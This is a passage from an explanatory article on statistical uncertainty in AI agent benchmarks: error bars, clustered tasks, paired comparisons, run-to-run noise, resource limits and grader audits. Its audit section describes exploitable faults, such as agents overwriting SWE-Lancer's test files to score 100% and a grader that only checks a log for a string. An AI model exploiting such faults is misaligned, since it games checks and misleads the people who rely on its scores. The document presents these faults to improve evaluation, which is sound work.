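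Kapoor and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from their five runs using Student's t distribution, which widens an interval to allow for the small number of runs. These intervals describe how the average would vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same 164 problems, but not how it would vary with different problems.

### Variance between tasks and within them

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024) covers both kinds of variation and shows how much each contributes to the standard error.

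Let x be the agent's probability of success on a task. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of x from one task to another. A single attempt at a task has variance x(1 − x), which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The average of x(1 − x) over all tasks is the within-task variance, W. If the agent makes K attempts at each of n tasks, then:

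standard error = √( (B + W/K) / n )

With one attempt per task, this reduces to the simple formula, because B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. Running more attempts per task reduces only W's contribution, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both B and W.

In Miller's example, the values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, this gives:

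| Attempts per task | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 |

Most of the reduction in standard error comes from the first few repeats. No number of repeats can bring it below 1.3 points, because the 500 tasks are only a sample.

With ten runs of a 500-task benchmark, the standard error is calculated by averaging the attempts at each task, then dividing the standard deviation of the 500 averages by the square root of 500. Putting all 5,000 marks into the simple formula gives 0.7 points, half the correct value, because ten attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

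Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from one third to 1 across questions, so that it averages 67%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same 75% of the questions right on every run. This raises its score and makes the between-task variance five times as large. Repeated runs would agree perfectly, but they would no longer measure the 67% average that the team set out to estimate.

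### Tasks from the same template

WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so their results aren't independent. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses their standard correction, which multiplies the variance by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (g − 1) × ρ

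Here g is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. WebArena has an average of 3.37 tasks per template. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5 = 2.18, which multiplies the standard error by √2.18, or about 1.48. The 95% interval around GPT-4's score of 14.41% widens from ±2.4 points to ±3.6 points. The benchmark is about as informative as 372 independent tasks.

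The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.2 would increase the standard error by 21%, and one of 0.74 would increase it by 66%. Qiu measured about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many versions of each. WebArena's versions differ more, so its correlation is probably lower. But the formula assumes that every template has the same number of tasks, and uneven groups make the error somewhat larger.

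Anyone who has the result for each task can calculate the clustered standard error directly, without assuming a correlation. Miller's formula is:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same group. The sum covers all such pairs and counts each in both orders. If the agent passed both tasks or failed both, the product is positive and the clustered standard error grows. On three benchmarks of ordinary questions, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times SE.

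Qiu tested how much clustering matters by drawing many samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between samples. When each sample had ten problems from each of ten templates, the score varied by 9.2 points, and simple 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ.

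SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, may have this problem too. Across 129 leaderboard submissions, Qiu found a median correlation within projects of only 0.034. But projects average about 42 tasks, so the design effect is 1 + 40.7 × 0.034, or about 2.4, slightly more than in the WebArena example. This figure is rough because the projects differ greatly in size, and it matters only for drawing conclusions about other projects.

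### The error of a weighted total

BFCL V4's overall score is a weighted average, so its parts need separate standard errors. The variance of the total is the sum of the parts' variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of total = Σ w² × p(1 − p) / n

The published scores reveal most of the group sizes. All the multi-turn scores quoted above are multiples of an eighth of a point, which fits 800 tasks. GLM-4.6's 55.70% and Qwen3-32B's 26.67% on memory fit 259 and 124 correct answers out of 465, and their live scores fit 1,351 items. The other single-call items divide roughly evenly between the last two groups, and their exact number hardly affects the result. For GLM-4.6, the sum is:

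| Part | Weight | Items | Score | Variance added (points²) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 200 | 77.50 | 0.349 | 41.6% |
| Memory | 20% | 465 | 55.70 | 0.212 | 25.3% |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 800 | 68.00 | 0.245 | 29.2% |
| Live | 10% | 1,351 | 80.90 | 0.011 | 1.4% |
| Non-live | 10% | about 1,150 | 87.56 | 0.009 | 1.1% |
| Hallucination | 10% | about 1,100 | 84.96 | 0.011 | 1.4% |
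| Total | | about 5,100 | 72.38 | 0.838 | 100% |

The standard error is the square root of 0.838, or 0.92 points, and the 95% interval is 70.6% to 74.2%. Putting 72.38% and 5,100 items into the simple formula would give a standard error of only 0.63 points.

Most of BFCL's items now have almost no effect on the precision of its total score. Web search makes up 4% of the items but contributes over 40% of the variance. Adding 200 web-search questions would reduce the variance about ten times as much as doubling the 3,600 single-call items.

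Even 0.92 points is probably too low, because this calculation treats all items as independent. Some of the multi-turn tasks appear to be altered versions of others, for example with a tool removed. If these tasks come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error of the total rises to 1.1 points.

### Two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so the gap between them varies less than either score does. To use this, a paired comparison calculates the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences.

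Take the two agents from the first section, which scored 80% and 83% on the same 500 tasks, and suppose their results overlap like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 45 | 55 |

The agents get the same result on 425 tasks, so only the other 75 separate them. B wins 45 of those and A wins 30. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of 75, divided by 500, or 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 points if we treat the scores as independent. The 95% interval shrinks from between −1.8 and +7.8 points to between −0.4 and +6.4. This is stronger evidence that B is the better agent than we get by treating the scores as independent, but a tie is still possible.

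In this example, the correlation between the two agents' results is 0.5. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks, so pairing usually helps. It requires no further runs, but it does need each agent's result on every task, which a leaderboard of totals doesn't provide.

Pairing works even better together with repeated attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the tasks are paired, most of the remaining noise usually comes from the models' varying answers, which averaging can reduce. For two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, Wang gives these as the smallest gaps that would count as statistically significant:

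| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over attempts | 2 to 4 points |

A team can also work out beforehand how many tasks it needs. Miller gives a formula for this. For a test at the usual 5% significance level and a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of size δ, it comes to:

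n = 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the four-in-five chance.

In the two-agent example, V is about 0.15, the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,300 tasks, far more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

Miller's own example also looks for a gap of 3 points and arrives at 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The 969 comes from an arithmetic error. The paper assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5, which makes V equal to 1/12, but it uses 1/9. The correct number is 727. The advice still isn't too strict for agents, because the example assumes that the models' answers don't vary between attempts. With one attempt per task and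 the within-task variance from Miller's earlier example, V is 5/12 and the benchmark needs about 3,600 tasks. Ten attempts per task would reduce that to about 1,000 tasks.

Comparing real agents usually takes fewer tasks than that. Agents solve many tasks nearly always and others almost never, so their results differ less often than an even spread of difficulty implies. This is why Liu and Han could expect to detect a 5-point gap with 445 tasks.

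### Small benchmarks and perfect scores

If an agent passes all 50 tasks of a benchmark, the simple formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the agent is perfect, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% has about a one-in-thirteen chance of passing all 50.

The formula fails here because it estimates the amount of chance variation from the observed score, and a perfect score leaves none. The interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 instead asks which true success rates are compatible with the result, and uses the variation that each of those rates would produce. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

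( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a perfect score, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + z²). With 50 tasks this is 50 / 53.84, so the interval runs from about 93% to 100%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the simple method on small benchmarks. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the reason averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve.) It gives the example of a 20-task tool-use benchmark where agents spell words with 26 tools that each type one letter. Some of the simple intervals on that benchmark had zero width, and others extended past 100%.

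The main simulation used 100 true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes, from 3 to 100 tasks. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of cases. The simple interval did so in 92.5% of cases with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson's interval performed well even on the smallest benchmarks.

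A Bayesian method also performed well. It assumes at first that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For 50 successes in 50 tasks, it gives a range from 93% to just under 100%. The approach also extends to harder problems. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with grouped tasks, or with two agents on the same tasks, only Bayesian methods designed for those situations gave intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

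These simulations favored the Bayesian methods because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions, such as one where most models do well, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the simple ones. This answers much of the objection for single scores, but grouped tasks require more assumptions, such as how much groups tend to differ, and data from only a few groups can't do much to correct wrong assumptions.

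The choice of method hardly matters on larger benchmarks. For 400 successes in 500 tasks, the simple interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and Wilson's from 76.3% to 83.3%. The choice does matter for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, for BFCL's 16-item category and for any score close to 0% or 100%. Wilson's interval is no harder to compute, so there is little reason not to use it for every plain success rate.

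### These tasks, or tasks like them

Statisticians agree on most of these formulas but not on what the interval should refer to. Wang describes a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Then B will win by two every time we repeat the test, so it is certainly better on these 100 questions. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's number of correct answers would typically change by about five, so a lead of two is almost no evidence of which model is better in general.

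Miller and Wang think benchmark users nearly always care about general ability, so the interval should account for the randomness in choosing the tasks. Wang allows exceptions where users care about the particular questions, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous unsolved problems.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the benchmark's tasks as fixed. Anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between them aren't a source of random variation. Ye considers this the right approach for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on it, but accepts treating the tasks as a sample when they stand in for a larger population.

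The dispute is over whether to include B, the between-task variance in Miller's formula. With ten attempts at each of 500 tasks and an even spread of difficulty, the standard error is 0.6 points without B and 1.4 points with it. If an agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the other half, the standard error would be zero without B and 2.2 points with it.

With only one run, you can't separate B from W. The simple formula then gives an interval for tasks like these, but it is wider than necessary for these exact tasks. Pooling the marks from many runs can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Ye cites a 2026 code evaluation paper by Zhou and colleagues (not the WebArena paper), which found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

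Which interval is right depends on the claim:

| Claim | Chance variation to include |
|---|---|
| A would beat B again if someone reran SWE-bench Verified | Attempts |
| An update made our agent worse at the 300 jobs it does for us | Attempts |
| A is better than B at fixing bugs in these 12 projects | Attempts and tasks |
| A is better than B at fixing bugs in Python projects | Attempts, tasks and projects |

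The best argument against the wider interval is the one from the first section, that benchmark tasks aren't really a random sample. Developers can also fit an agent to the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP, which led WebArena's leaderboard with 35.8%, contained fixed instructions for particular kinds of WebArena task, such as the URL format for a user's forum profile. Its score may fairly reflect its performance on those 812 tasks, but even a correctly calculated wider interval would be a poor guide to how it would do on other websites.

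This objection is a reason to trust claims about performance beyond the benchmark less, but switching to the narrower interval would make those claims look more certain. If two agents can't be distinguished even if we generously assume the tasks are a random sample, the benchmark gives no good grounds for calling one better in general. Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know how an agent will do on their own work, so the wider interval is the better default for them. The narrower one suits developers who want to know whether a change had any effect on a fixed set of tests.

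Researchers who repeat their runs can report one interval for the benchmark's own tasks and another for the wider population of tasks, but they need to say which is which. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers the testing of models that screen scientific literature, recommends stating which population a confidence interval applies to. A score of "80% ± 1" could come from a single run of about 6,000 tasks, or from about six runs of the same 500 tasks if roughly half of the variance is within tasks. The second result would be much weaker evidence about performance on other tasks.

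## What repeated runs showed about noise in agent scores

A single run can't show how much of an agent's score was luck. Only repeated attempts can show how much of the variance in Miller's formula comes from the tasks and how much from the agent's inconsistency on each one. From late 2025, several teams ran enough attempts to measure both.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model ten times in every combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures, producing 60,000 trajectories. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in one of the scaffolds, R2E-Gym. The researchers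 wrote the other, nano-agent, so none of the models could have been trained in it.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
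| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation, not a confidence interval. It is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup.

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. So if a developer changes an agent, reruns it once and gains 2 points, the change may have had no effect. A developer who ran an agent ten times and published only the best result would, on average, overstate the agent's mean score by about 2.3 points.

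The noise comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% only sometimes, and none of the remaining 47.1%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent is steadier, with mixed results on 27.1% of the tasks.

Retrying helps a lot. The largest gain from one attempt to five was 24.9 points, when Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 rose from 35.4% to about 60%. In nano-agent, the same model reached 63.8% with one attempt.

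### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs repeatable

Runs at temperature 0 differ because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. On a server that handles many requests together, that order can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

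Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median divergence came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, a delay of only a few sentences.

In one example, the task was to make Django's `Paginator` class, which divides long lists into pages, work in an ordinary Python loop. Qwen3-32B failed in one run and succeeded in another with the same settings, including temperature 0. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then the failed run continued with "Let me search" and the successful one with "Let me check". In the failed run, the model guessed which file it needed and searched only there. The file was right, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. In the successful run, it searched the whole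 directory and read more of the code. We can't tell from one pair of runs whether the wording decided the outcome, because later steps could also have varied by chance.

The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs in the table and lower in none. The increases could be due to chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter.

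### How much more runs can remove

Take DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The simple formula for one run of 500 tasks gives a variance of 0.344 × 0.656 / 500, which is 4.5 squared points, or a standard error of 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so repetition accounts for 1.5², or about 2.25 squared points. That is half of the total. The other half comes from having only these 500 tasks, and rerunning them doesn't reduce it:

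| Runs of the same 500 tasks | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 |

The same calculation for all twelve setups gives repetition a share of the variance ranging from 18% to 94%, and 49% when all the variances are added together. The extremes are unreliable because each is based on ten runs, but half is a reasonable rule of thumb for agents like these on this benchmark.

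Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap between them, at the usual 5% significance level. The columns are for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed:

| True gap | Deviation 0.7 | Deviation 1.5 | Deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
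| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many runs. The 80 runs of the two models the researchers hosted themselves took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 hours per run. At that rate, comparing two such agents would take about 800 GPU hours with nine runs each and over 3,000 with 36 runs each.

These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the half of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. A paired comparison would remove only part of that variance.

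### The intraclass correlation

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used one number to describe this split. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single attempts that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the between-task variance and W is the within-task variance, as in Miller's formula. An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and an ICC of 0 means every task gives it the same chance of success. The ICC is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

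Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it on GAIA's 165 public questions with 64 attempts at each. Both models could search the web:

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

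On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight model setups. Some of the inconsistency may come from the scoring rather than the models, because a second model judged the answers and attempts that ran past two minutes counted as wrong.

GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at Level 1, 64 on each of 53 questions, but the 95% interval for its score still runs from 14.0% to 31.4%. Averaging the attempts on each question removes almost all the noise from the agent's inconsistency, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few questions.

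Mustahsan and colleagues recommend measuring the ICC with 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their estimates kept falling as they added attempts. Most of that fall appears to come from their method, which estimates B from the spread of the questions' average scores. With few attempts, those averages also contain some of the agent's inconsistency. Subtracting that part (W divided by the number of attempts) removes most of the drift. For GPT-5 on Level 1, the published estimate is 0.797 with two attempts and 0.774 with 64, and the correction brings the two-attempt estimate to 0.774 as well. Corrected estimates from two attempts are within about 0.015 of the final value in five of the six cases in the table. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where it solved very little. Any one pair of attempts could still be misleading, but a team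 that can't run 32 attempts per question can learn a lot from a few.

An agent can have a low ICC even when its results vary little between runs, because the ICC also depends on how much scores differ between tasks. GPT-4o has the lowest ICC in the table on Level 3, and Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results there "essentially unreliable". But its within-task variance on Level 3 is about 0.044, lower than GPT-5's 0.054 on Level 1, where the ICC is much higher. GPT-4o failed nearly all the Level 3 questions, so its scores differed little between questions, and a small amount of inconsistency made up most of the variance.

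When one agent replaces another inside a larger system, Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This is a poor test because a less consistent agent can still be more accurate. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Each question was attempted 64 times, so GPT-5's lead on these questions isn't luck. The main doubt about its lead is the small sample of 50 questions.

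### Newer models and longer tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on GAIA's public questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their measure is:

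outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that it solves in four of five attempts scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton University researchers suggest on the project's website that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

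A simpler explanation for some of the small models' consistency may be that they fail often. The measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time can't score below 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score close to 0.

Faulty tasks don't seem to explain the inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Accuracy rose, but consistency didn't reliably improve. They also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and some models' scores dropped noticeably.

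On longer tasks, scores can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 tasks in 23 business web applications. Most tasks take over 100 steps, and agents earn partial credit for reaching checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling an employee's grievance, three times from the same starting state and scored 0%, 21.4% and 67.9%. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%.

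Shi and colleagues conclude that a single run can be highly misleading. That is clearly true for a single task, but variation on individual tasks partly averages out over a benchmark. The three scores on the grievance task have a standard deviation of about 35 points. If every task varied that much, the average over 106 tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 3.4 points between runs.

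The typical task probably varies much less. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so 8 points suggests a standard deviation of nearly 10 points per task, or about 1 point for the whole benchmark. The top three models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%, which is too close to rank them. The fourth scored 37.0%, and run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

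### Memory limits

Repeated runs on the same computers can't reveal an error that the computers cause every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes such an error on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even briefly. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient.

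The company's engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all:

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About +2 points |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. The score hardly improved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, and the change of about 2 points was within the noise.

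Beyond that, the test itself became easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can explain less than half of the increase. The rest came from agents using methods that hadn't been possible before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing several large Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A tight limit favors the second approach, so it could change which model ranks higher.

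The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, though they didn't measure this.

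Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the agents had matching setups. It also recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set its resources.

Three points is a minimum, because chance adds to the effect of the setup. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared neighbouring agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, each with at least five attempts per task. When it treated the tasks as a sample, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours were within the noise. Neighbours are the hardest agents to separate, so this doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless. But the agents in 5th to 13th place all scored between 62% and 67%.

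### Scaffolds again

Liu and Han's control runs showed how easily noise can pass for a scaffold effect. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev also found small differences in success when they tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and the 95% intervals included zero for all but the largest gap. An 8-point gap is only four of the 50 tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

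The scaffolds differed much more clearly in cost than in success rate. Some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Success rates would give a company little help in choosing between them, so cost would be a much more useful comparison.

But some scaffold effects are too large to be noise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym over ten runs each, a gap of nearly 29 points, while the standard deviation in each scaffold was 1.5 points or less. Part of the reason may be that Bjarnason and colleagues allowed up to 500 tool calls in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a scaffold called Terminus 2 than in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus 2, the slower scaffold, had mainly been running out of time.

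### When one run is enough

Whether one run is enough depends on the size of the gap, the number of tasks and the claim. The table gives the gap between two single runs that chance would exceed only 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. It assumes that both succeed about a third of the time and are as inconsistent as DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym:

| Tasks | Claim about these tasks | Claim about tasks like them |
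|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

A paired comparison would lower the figures in the last column. On a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified, one run per agent is therefore enough to establish a 10-point lead, as long as the setups match. One run is also enough to show that an agent is far from usable, or to collect failed trajectories for someone to read.

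When more tasks are available, adding them can lower the standard error much more than repeating attempts on the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 attempts on a benchmark where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts at the same task. Running four attempts on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than running 40 attempts on each of ten tasks. By the same formula, running one attempt on each of 400 tasks would cut the 100-task standard error by almost half.

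## What audits showed about wrong graders and broken tasks

Repeated runs don't expose a faulty grader, so since 2024 several teams have read what the agents did and checked what the tests require. The scoring errors they found were often as large as the variation in scores between runs.

### Screening SWE-bench by hand

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, which it treats as a possible danger. In a test of risk, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that lowered scores unfairly. A scikit-learn user complained that a setting called `copy` had no effect. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test passes only if the program warns that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the project's programmers chose in a discussion the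 agent never saw.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two scales: how vague the issue was, and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3 on either scale. Vague issues affected 38.3% of the tasks, and unfair tests affected 61.1%. These and a few other faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that survived, OpenAI took as many of the time-consuming ones as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

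GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new set, SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise came from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of those in the new set would take a programmer over an hour, compared with about 22% in the full benchmark. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible ones.

The developers rated whether the tests reject correct solutions. They did not rate whether the tests accept wrong solutions, though they could mention this in a comment. The screening could therefore do a lot to correct scores that were too low, but little to correct scores that were too high.

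### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looked for both broken tasks and wrong graders. It set two conditions for a sound benchmark. The first, task validity, is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

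Their checklist turns these conditions into items a developer can tick off. For task validity, the developer should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and supply a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. The items for outcome validity depend on the grader. A text match shouldn't reward an agent for listing every possible answer, and a check of the final state should include things the agent should have left alone. If a model does the judging, the developer should provide evidence that it is accurate. A third part covers reporting, including measures of statistical significance.

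Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, τ-bench, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met all the reporting criteria. For some of the faults, they measured the effect on scores. They did the same for CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, which they were revising:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
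|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks meant to be impossible | Such an agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
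| WebArena | Text matches ignore irrelevant extra content, and the judge accepts an empty reply as "N/A" | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, so 13 of 46 checks stopped working | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for the command SLEEP in a log, not for whether it ran | 32.5 points too high |

These figures measure different things. The 100% on SWE-Lancer is the score a cheating agent could get, not evidence that any agent on the leaderboard cheated. The KernelBench figure comes from real submissions. The 28 points on OSWorld equal the share of browser tasks that had broken, so the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have completed all 13 broken tasks. Those 13 are worth at most 3.5 points across OSWorld's 369 tasks.

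The τ-bench result is the most troubling for anyone who has relied on published scores, because the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. A working agent can lose points on the impossible tasks by changing the database when it should have refused.

Later benchmark developers have used the checklist. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts, reports run-to-run variance and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

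### What grader errors do to a score

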